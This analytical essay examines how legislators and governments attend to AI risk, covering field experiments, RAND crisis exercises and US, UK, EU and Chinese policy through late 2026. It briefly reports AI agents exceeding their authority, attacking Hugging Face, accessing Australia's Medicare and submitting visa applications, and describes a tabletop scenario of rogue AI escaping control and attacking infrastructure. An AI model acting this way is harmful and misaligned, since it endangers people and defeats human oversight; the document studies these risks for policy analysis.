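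The narratives' topics included growing competition between the United States and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. The expert messages gave neutral facts and a link to a fact sheet. The control message gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar in December 2021, or attended it.

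Engagement was 34 per cent higher with a narrative than with the control message, and 28 per cent higher with expert information. The six-point difference is too small to show that narratives work better than expert information. Legislators engaged with the ethical framing as much as with the economic one, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held regardless of party.

These are relative increases, so the number of extra offices depends on how many would have engaged anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approach went to a third of the offices, or about 2,433, and that 5 per cent of the control group engaged. About 122 control offices would then have engaged, and a 34 per cent increase would mean 41 more among those sent the story. More than nine in ten of the offices sent the story would still have ignored it.

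The control message also makes the result harder to interpret. It linked to an organisation's website, which is probably less tempting to click than a story about a wrongful arrest, whatever the subject. Some of the increase may therefore reflect curiosity about that story. A click may also have come from an aide whose legislator never heard about it.

Some American state legislatures meet for about a month a year, while others are more professional, with full-time members and many staff. The more professional legislatures engaged much more with the emails. Schiff and Schiff call this a dilemma, since the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most. But they could not assign professionalism at random. A state with a full-time legislature may also have more technology companies or more educated voters, so staff may not explain the difference. States that had not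 yet legislated on AI also engaged more, which suggests that the emails reached some people for whom the subject was new.

The experiment took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI was an obscure subject for most state legislators then, but it is familiar to them now. An email might get more clicks today because legislators already care about AI, or fewer because so many other people are writing to them about it.

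Research on substance use suggests that stories may have an advantage with some audiences. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. The recipients were federal and state policymakers who had already spoken or legislated on the subject. They may have known the basic facts, which would make a fact sheet less useful to them than to a legislator who was new to AI.

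### Briefing legislators on real bills

Publicly supporting a bill is a bigger commitment for a legislator than a click, because it carries some political risk. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) tested whether information could change legislators' positions on bills. He worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a southern state legislature, a group of members interested in military veterans. In 2015 he researched 16 bills and briefed about 75 legislators on four randomly chosen bills each. A briefing consisted of a one-page report on each bill and about 15 minutes of discussion.

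Legislators were 60 per cent more likely to cosponsor a bill if Zelizer had briefed them on it. In an interview for *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann, 2022), Zelizer said he gained roughly one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators he spoke to. Together, these figures imply that a briefing raised the cosponsorship rate from about 8 per cent to about 13 per cent.

One bill had a drafting flaw, and Zelizer criticized the bill in a briefing. Legislators who received the briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This comes closer to testing competence than a click does, because legislators used the information to avoid a mistake rather than simply becoming keener on whatever was brought to their attention. But it was only one bill, and they may just have trusted Zelizer, in which case a lobbyist with the same access could perhaps have talked them out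 of supporting a good bill.

Zelizer also found that information polarised legislators. It made those already inclined to support a bill more likely to do so, but did not persuade those who were unlikely to support it. The briefings were on veterans' affairs, a subject American politicians seldom fight over. If briefings can widen disagreement there, they might widen it more on a technology that divides the parties. However, legislators usually know more about controversial subjects and may pay less attention to a briefing on them.

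When Zelizer returned in 2016, he tested whether the information spread between legislators who shared offices, and found that it did. The effect on a briefed legislator's office mate was about 60 per cent as large as the direct effect, so about 33 briefings would produce one extra cosponsor among the office mates. Much of the information probably spread through assistants. Zelizer, who had a desk in one of the shared rooms, noticed that they talked to each other all day.

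Christian Fong, whom Grossmann also interviewed, found something similar in the US Congress. He studied members who joined a committee partway through a session, often because another member had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had previously cosponsored a new committee member's bills voted with that member about four more times during the session. That is a small change across hundreds of votes, but these colleagues already agreed 73 per cent of the time, which left limited room for an increase. The committee assignments were not random, but studying mid-session vacancies avoids much of the upheaval that follows an election.

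Fong first read bills himself, and could not work out how he would vote on about three-quarters of them. Legislators who have the same difficulty with AI could follow a colleague who understands it. This supports the hope, from the 2013 argument about elites and AI, that politicians can act on good advice without mastering the technology. But they would have to follow the right colleague, since a confident specialist who is wrong would spread the mistake just as a correct one would spread good advice.

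Briefings could not overcome every obstacle, either. Students training to be military officers had to take extra classes, which used up their state scholarship before they graduated. One bill in Zelizer's study would have exempted those classes from the scholarship's limit. It seemed likely to be popular, but it failed because it would have cost perhaps half a million dollars and the state had no spare money. This was what McConnell and 't Hart call reluctant inaction.

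### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

Cosponsoring a bill does not make it law, but Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, followed information all the way to a change in policy. They worked with a Brazilian association of local governments. The mayors of its members are in some ways good stand-ins for national leaders, because voters elect them directly and they have considerable personal power over municipal policy.

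Hjort and colleagues took 1,818 mayors who were due to attend a convention in Brasília in 2016 and invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research into a policy of sending taxpayers letters reminding them to pay. The presenter explained how researchers evaluate policies and described studies in which reminders had increased tax payments. The session drew 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors, which is quite a high figure given that they could have spent the time making contacts or at other sessions.

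Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending reminders. In the control group, 32 per cent were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points, or about a third. The effect of an invitation was smaller because most invited mayors stayed away. If the invitation made no difference to those who stayed away, its average effect was

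0.379 × 10 ≈ 3.8 percentage points,

which is about 33 more municipalities among the 881.

Hjort and colleagues considered other explanations for the change besides the evidence. Mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, or the session may have made them think more about unpaid taxes. The second explanation looks unlikely, because the session did not lead them to adopt another common policy, financial incentives for paying. The experiment could not rule out that a recommendation without any evidence would have worked just as well.

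In the experiment, mayors with a college education were more likely to attend the session, but there was little sign that it affected different kinds of leaders differently. If this pattern is real, education affected whether mayors paid attention more than how they used the information. However, the study was too small to rule out moderate differences, and all the mayors who attended had chosen to.

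A separate experiment by the same team tested how well leaders judge evidence. In it, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They could then see the results of a real study by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most of those who saw the results moved their estimates towards the study's findings, and they gave large studies more weight than small ones.

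Their judgement was still imperfect. About a quarter of the officials who received results did not change their estimates, and rough calculations suggest that officials gave too little weight to sample size by the standards of statistical theory. They also valued American studies no less than studies from countries closer to Brazil in income, although local conditions might affect how well a programme works. Hjort and colleagues found little evidence that officials favoured results that matched their existing beliefs, which is encouraging, but few people have strong political loyalties about the size of an effect on test scores.

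The main difficulty with a new technology is that it may have no equivalent of the reminder letter. The letters were cheap, the mayors could order them without anyone's permission, and researchers had tested them repeatedly. No adviser in 1946 could have shown Truman trials of international control, and rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, have only a short record. The mayors also had more than a year to act, so the experiment did not test how well they would decide in an emergency.

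### Crisis exercises

Crisis exercises involve larger and more urgent decisions than these experiments do. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the development of advanced AI, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. Each team chooses policies and investments over several rounds, and facilitators decide the outcomes.

Facilitators reviewed 43 of these games over four years and noticed recurring patterns. Players often raced, which made the situation more dangerous, and good outcomes usually required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Teams reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. An unexpected crisis could also change the course of a game.

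This resembles James Miller's prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China but is not independent evidence for it, because the designers decided how much a team gains by being first and how dangerous it is to hurry. If they had made hurrying more dangerous or being first less valuable, players might have raced less. The facilitators' impressions are most useful on what the rules left open, such as how players tried to get out of a race once they saw where it was going.

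The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has run a larger series of shorter exercises. By autumn 2025 it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, all about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Rich Girven of the RAND team says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

Most of the published results come from exercises in which players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Staff brief the players on a crisis, a facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the situation then changes, usually for the worse. The players recommend what the president should do, but nobody plays the president, so the exercises show how advisers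 might disagree but not how a president would choose between them.

### A cyberattack with no known author

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and robots, disrupts water and power supplies, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players do not know at first who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

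Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One group was made up entirely of officials, while another had only one official. Smith and colleagues do not compare officials' recommendations with analysts', so their results cannot show whether government experience improved decisions.

Players spent much of the first half trying to work out who had attacked. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent any Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its cooperation, so the players looked for measures that would help in every case, such as protecting critical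 infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

Participants also had trouble carrying out their plans. They wanted to shut down infected machines, but did not know which ones were most at risk, whether the government could shut them down selectively, or how to coordinate with the companies that made them. Many of the relevant experts worked for private AI companies. In the second half of the exercise, participants wanted to attack the rogue AI but were unsure how, and their suggestions ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

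Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither reached agreement on what civilians should do. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

Most of these obstacles were shortages of state capacity. The players were attentive, since the exercise made them think about nothing else for two hours, and some had held senior office. But they lacked information, legal and technical means of shutting systems down, and plans prepared in advance. An able leader could have put these in place before the crisis, but could have done much less once it began.

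All four groups said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital against a rogue AI. Their agreement is limited evidence of what other groups would conclude. If only half of all such groups would reach that conclusion, four groups chosen at random would all reach it about 6 per cent of the time. The players also had similar professional backgrounds, and RAND had invited many of them because of their interest in AI.

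### Racing or reaching an agreement

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have achieved AGI already and asks the government for support. RAND uses the same main title for its reports on the other scenarios.

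Players who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow China's, while those who worried more about the safety of humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. All of them had received the same information about the rivalry, so the situation alone did not determine what they recommended, which counts against the strongest structural theories.

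This evidence is still far from showing that a president's beliefs would change the outcome. A real president who wanted an agreement would have to persuade Congress, the military and the Chinese government, while the players only had to persuade each other.

Players had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were credible before they could choose. Each came either from a party with an interest in making it or from intelligence that might be wrong. American leaders faced similar uncertainty about the German atomic bomb in 1942. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

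The exercise got experienced people to give AI their full attention, and many of their suggestions were about building the technology faster. The players often recommended more investment, looser energy regulation and giving AI companies access to government data, in some cases classified data.

### Newer exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger set of ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, and governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI had made existing biological threats worse or changed them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease monitoring and early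 warning.

Early warning would help in any pandemic, whether or not AI contributed to it. As in the cyberattack scenario, players who disagreed about the nature of the threat could agree on a measure that would be useful either way.

Exercises in Europe suggest that officials outside Washington face some of the same difficulties. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had funded and publicly supported the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

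The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also could not independently test how dangerous FlowGPT was and had to rely on its developer, which had obvious reasons to play down the risk. This was the trade-off between expertise and control that Johansen and Kruck describe.

Halfway through, a rival released an equally capable "open-weight" model, which anyone could download and run, with few safety restrictions. Any influence the officials had over FlowGPT's developer was then of little use. They also found that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely. Among other things, they wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis and their own experts to test AI models.

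### Assumptions built into the exercises

The exercises consistently found that governments need more technical expertise and more plans, but their design made that finding likely. The Robot Insurgency exercises aimed to identify the capabilities and "playbooks", or prepared plans, that players wanted. Notetakers recorded both explicit requests and any needs that the discussion seemed to imply. Players facing an overwhelming attack are unlikely to say that the government already has everything it needs, and these players did not have to give up another programme to pay for what they asked for.

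The designers also chose the threat. Robot Insurgency assumes that an AI can escape control and spread worldwide within 12 to 18 months, while most other things stay the same. A player who thought such an escape impossible would still have had to play along. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasized the risk of losing control. Some of RAND's funding for the work came from donors known for their concern about AI risk, including the investor Jaan Tallinn, although RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

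No exercise had a control group, so nobody knows what the same players would have recommended with a better briefing or a different chair, or whether players who had studied AI beforehand would have done better. Smith and colleagues plan future runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly. If the researchers gave that ability to some groups at random, and outside judges rated every group's recommendations without knowing which groups had it, they could measure how much it helped. But with only four groups, one unusually good chair could determine the result, so a fair test would need dozens of groups.

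The same approach could test attention, by giving some groups a briefing on AI a month earlier. It could also test judgement better if the alarm were sometimes false. Ford's advisers in 1976 could not be sure the danger was real, but in Robot Insurgency it always is, so a player who recommends drastic action early will tend to look wise by the end.

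## Governments and AI, 2023–2026

Unlike players in a crisis exercise, who respond to a scripted alarm, governments since 2023 have had to decide how much attention AI deserved while the evidence was still coming in and other problems competed for their time. Their record shows how much attention they gave AI and what officials did with it, but not yet whether that attention was enough.

### Counting attention

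Legislators' public writing is a rough measure of what they are thinking about. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019. Members of Congress posted 1,477, less than one per member per year, while the public posted about 4.9 million. Schiff also counted how many messages treated AI as a matter of ethics, of innovation or of competition between countries.

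| Share of messages about AI | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Congress | 28% | 28% | 13% |

Schiff then tested whether one group's messages helped predict another group's later ones. When the public wrote more about AI, members of Congress tended to do the same afterwards. This was true of AI in general and of its economic side, but not of ethics, which took up a much larger share of Congress's messages than of the public's. Members may have picked up their interest in ethics from experts or their own staff. Schiff cautions that the method gives only limited evidence about causes. A news story that reached the public before it reached Congress would produce the same pattern.

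Between 2019 and 2022, American state legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills but enacted only five measures that regulated the technology, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026).

Jacobson and colleagues followed up the email experiment on AI with a survey of state legislators. They wrote to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129, or about 2 per cent, replied. Of those, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no reliable difference between the parties. But support for giving government more capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. Formal regulation was favoured by 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans.

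The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the true gap between the parties over expertise could be anywhere from about 13 to 49 points, even if the respondents were typical. They may not have been, since legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than most. The pattern still matters for state capacity, because legislators could agree that AI needed attention but disagree about whether government should hire the people to deal with it.

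### How AI became a party issue

Four case studies by Jacobson and colleagues show how agreement broke down. In 2019 Idaho's Republican legislature voted to let the public inspect the software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. It won broad support after its sponsor dropped that requirement and argued for transparency instead.

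The same year, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties requiring employers to notify applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, a small bloc of Republicans opposed a proposal that some employers report the race of applicants, although it included no penalties.

Colorado's 2021 law on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Insurers and business groups testified against it or asked for large changes, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and no academics testified. A 2022 bill on facial recognition was stricter in some ways, but six academics supported it and some Republicans voted for it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics helped. However, businesses opposed this bill much less, and only two witnesses spoke against it, so the comparison cannot show how much the academics contributed.

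These cases suggest that politicians cooperate most easily while a problem is vague and the remedy is mild. If so, more attention could make agreement harder, because it brings detailed proposals and organised lobbying. Jacobson and colleagues think this has been happening since 2022. Their cases date from 2019 to 2022 and include only bills that passed, so they show how the process could work but not how common it is.

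### Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, took an unusually personal interest in AI. In 2023 his government gave a taskforce on frontier AI an initial £100 million and invited other governments to a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there acknowledging that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, whose staff test such models for dangerous capabilities.

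Sunak lost the general election in July 2024. The Labour government kept the institute and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute, with a stronger focus on crime and national security. Sunak's attention to AI had given the government specialists who could keep testing models after he left office and while his successor was busy with other things. The institute also has to meet Herbert Simon's condition, because it saves ministers time only if it reduces a great deal of technical information to a few warnings they can use.

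Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and he chose not to give the institute legal powers. The institute therefore depends on companies to let it test their models. A company that stopped cooperating would break no law, although it might damage its reputation.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Sunak. Governments were already paying attention to AI because of ChatGPT, and the United States announced its own institute during the week of the summit, so another prime minister might well have created something similar. The summit and the size of the early budget are more likely to be due to him, because few other leaders were offering either at the time.

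### The EU's legal powers

Individual leaders had less influence on the European Union's approach. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and the original text contained little about general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for these models after the release. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted making such rules binding, partly to protect European developers, but the Act that became law in 2024 included binding rules.

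Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Body | Origin | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
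| UK AI Security Institute | Sunak's government, 2023 | None; companies give access voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Biden's administration, 2023, under another name | None; companies give access voluntarily |
| EU AI Office | European Commission, 2024 | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines through the Commission |

State capacity depends on staff and money as well as legal powers. The EU's AI Office had more than 100 staff in 2025, but they had many other duties under the AI Act, and the office had to compete with AI companies for engineers. Congress allowed the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for 2024, far less than the British taskforce's initial budget.

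The European enforcement powers are too new to judge by results. A first year without a fine could mean that companies are complying or that officials are reluctant to confront American firms. Hanson and Sigman's warning about measuring capacity by its effects applies here.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order directing agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026).

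This is fairly good evidence that leaders affect policy, because the election calendar set the date and neither AI nor the rivalry with China changed much that week. It does not show an equally large effect on safety, because the Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in 2024 but never finished it.

The Trump administration kept the American institute in a different form, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In both Britain and the United States, a body with staff remained after the leader who set it up left office, whereas Biden's order ended with his presidency.

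Trump gave AI a good deal of attention in 2025, most of it aimed at building and using the technology. The White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance". It lists orders on childhood cancer research, a scientific programme called the Genesis Mission, and a national policy framework. The web address for the framework order gives its purpose as eliminating "state law obstruction". Counting executive orders would therefore capture the president's attention to AI, but not the fact that one order was meant to remove controls.

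The administration moved towards some oversight in 2026. In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on testing frontier models, then cancelled the event. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China.

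Trump signed a nearly identical order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *Trump AI Order* (Penti, McNicholas and Kim, 2026) describes it as setting up a framework for collaboration between government and industry. The NSA decides which models have cyber capabilities serious enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other partners get it. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

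The pressure on Trump therefore delayed the order by days and seems to have changed little of its content. But the May draft had also ruled out licensing, after some officials publicly compared their plans to how the government approves medicines. Companies may have had more influence before the draft was written than on the night before the ceremony.

The NSA's role has a precedent in Reagan's 1984 computer security directive, which also put an intelligence agency in charge of judging risks in civilian technology. The NSA has expertise that few others can match, but it also has an interest in finding out what new models can do in cyberattacks. Its tests are classified, so outsiders will struggle to check its conclusions.

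### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controlling and auditing frontier models. He also signed Executive Order 14434 that day, telling agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

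The order has almost no immediate effect on companies because it imposes no duties on them and has no penalties, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. Under the order, the president's science adviser was to propose a new legal definition by late November, which could change which products the existing laws cover, but only if Congress adopts it. In October Trump posted that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". The order and the post suggest that a president can give a technology plenty of attention without deciding anything about its risks.

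Five days after the accord, on 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The members include the vice-president, two cabinet secretaries and Sacks, who had reportedly opposed the May draft (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

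The Force's formal meeting on 15 October started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The members discussed no new laws or rules. The Pentagon's representative, Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other problems early. The first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's own report is due around 12 February 2027 and was still pending in early December 2026.

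Supporters can point out that the Force brings together senior people with direct access to the president. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, and Clayton called the first meeting "very good". Voluntary commitments may also matter more than they appear to, because, as Arnold & Porter note, they can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone suing a careless developer could then cite the accord as the normal standard.

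Critics from opposite sides object to this approach. Mint's opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* calls Clayton's remit a fine start but says Washington had until recently been worryingly disengaged from overseeing AI. Others think even voluntary review could slow American companies down, as the pressure on Trump in May showed. The accord, which Trump has called "morally binding", is weak because a company that breaks its promises faces no legal penalty.

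It is unclear from the Force's membership whether it has the capacity for the work. All four of its leaders already run large organisations or programmes, so they will have to divide their time between those and AI. Their seniority will help them get other agencies to act, but someone with technical knowledge will have to judge what the companies report.

The Justice Department has set up its own task force. According to National Law Review (2026), its aims include coordinating cases, preventing criminals and foreign states from misusing AI, and advising on rules that avoid burdening innovation. Prosecutors may have to notify it before opening an investigation, which could prevent duplication but also slow them down. Its stated purpose is to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by others, not to check that American developers keep control of their own models.

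### The midterm elections

In an exit poll at the midterm elections on 3 November, two-thirds of respondents thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two donor groups, both with technology industry money, fought over regulation. Public First's funders include Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, and Leading the Future's include the investor Marc Andreessen.

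| Group | Aim | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | Lighter federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence about voters, because the group supported many candidates in safe seats. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI groups lost, though this count probably covers a narrower set of races. The candidate who lost in South Carolina was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. On the other side, Public First spent $15 million in a New York primary in June on Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, but he also lost, to a candidate whose side had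 $8 million from Leading the Future.

Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. It is much harder to show that AI decided who controls Congress. *US midterms* (The Straits Times) points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

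Opposition to data centres is also a narrow kind of attention to AI. Someone who doesn't want one nearby may have no opinion on how companies should test their models. A politician who responds to that voter could slow AI development without making it safer.

Democrats will have more power to investigate from January 2027. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Democrats who promise subpoenas and want AI to be a top priority. Hearings could reveal information that companies have kept private, but Trump can veto any resulting bill. The new members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado. If Fong's finding about committee members holds for AI, some colleagues will follow their lead, though probably those who already agree with them.

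### Attention needs information

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, so for two to four months no minister could have responded, however competent or interested in AI.

The delay was not neglect of the incident itself, because the government had no usable warning. A critic could still say that Australia had neglected to prepare, either by not requiring foreign companies to report such incidents or by not being able to detect them. Whether that is fair depends, under McConnell and 't Hart's possibility principle, on what Australia could realistically have done. Better monitoring of a public health system was realistic, but a duty on an American company to report everything its agents did would have been much harder to enforce.

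This case also shows a limit of measuring attention through speeches and bills, which record only how leaders respond to what they know. In the model of attention and competence, a leader cannot attend to an incident that a company has not discovered or disclosed. Michael's reporting system could help the American government with this problem, but other countries would still depend on Washington or the company to tell them.

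### China and the American dialogue

China's leaders have paid attention to AI for longer than most other leaders. In 2017 the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2023 it issued binding rules on public chatbots and similar services. Those rules cover political content as well as safety, so they show that the government can control companies, but not that it prioritizes the same dangers as foreign critics.

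Xi Jinping and Trump met three times between January and November 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as well as alerts about serious incidents. But he warned that there should be "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

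A week later, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because, as the Robot Insurgency exercises showed, an attack by a rogue AI may at first look like an attack by China. Officials who have never tested the channel might not believe a message denying responsibility.

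Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but neither side announced a breakthrough. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made a similar case to the UN Security Council in September, and his arguments are likely to influence the new legal definition, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

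A shared alert channel is much less ambitious than international control. It requires no inspections and no limits on either country's models, so it avoids the conflict between transparency and security that helped defeat the plans of 1946. It also gives neither government a way to check what the other is building. Agreement on the channel is therefore weak evidence that the two countries could agree on anything stricter.

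Trump attributed the good relations to personality, telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Yet days before the summit, his administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology. Analysts saw the new curbs and political change in Washington as threats to the truce (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). The leaders' personal attention could get an agreement started, but it did not remove the rivalry that James Miller describes. An arrangement that relies on two leaders may also not outlast them, and Trump has two years left in office.

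### How fast the American government responded

From OpenAI's finding on 20 July to Trump's announcement of the Force on 4 October was 76 days. One way to judge that delay is to compare it with the pace of AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, or about 122 days, the delay was

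76 / 122 ≈ 0.6 of a doubling.

The tasks would have become about 54 per cent longer in that time, since 2 to the power of 0.62 is about 1.54.

The rate is very uncertain. In January 2026, METR estimated 89 days for the period since 2024, but 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Several later estimates are close to four months. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that limit by spring 2026.

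| Event | Days after 20 July | Doublings at 89 days | Doublings at 122 days | Doublings at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord, 29 September | 71 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Force announced, 4 October | 76 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Force's first formal meeting, 15 October | 87 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Force's report due, about 12 February 2027 | 207 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Seventy-six days is quick for a government, but the date of the report is more worrying. By the time officials settle what the government is responsible for, models will probably be able to do tasks two to five times as long as those they could do in July. A report based on that summer's incidents could be partly out of date when it appears.

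The comparison is rough because a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and safeguards may improve at the same time. The calculation also starts when a company made a discovery, and the president may have heard about it later. Announcing a task force does not itself reduce risk, so if these steps lead to an effective response, it will have taken at least 76 days.

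### Did visible signals produce safety measures?

Events since 2023 test two claims from the 2013 argument, that signals would probably precede human-level AI and that elites would probably respond with safety measures. Visible signals have appeared. ChatGPT showed the public what language models could do, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations.

Whether governments took safety measures depends on what counts as one. At a reasonable minimum, a measure should make a developer do something that officials can check. The European rules do this, and Biden's reporting requirement would have done so if it had lasted. The accord, the two executive orders of 2026 and the Force do not so far, although Michael's reporting system might if reporting becomes compulsory.

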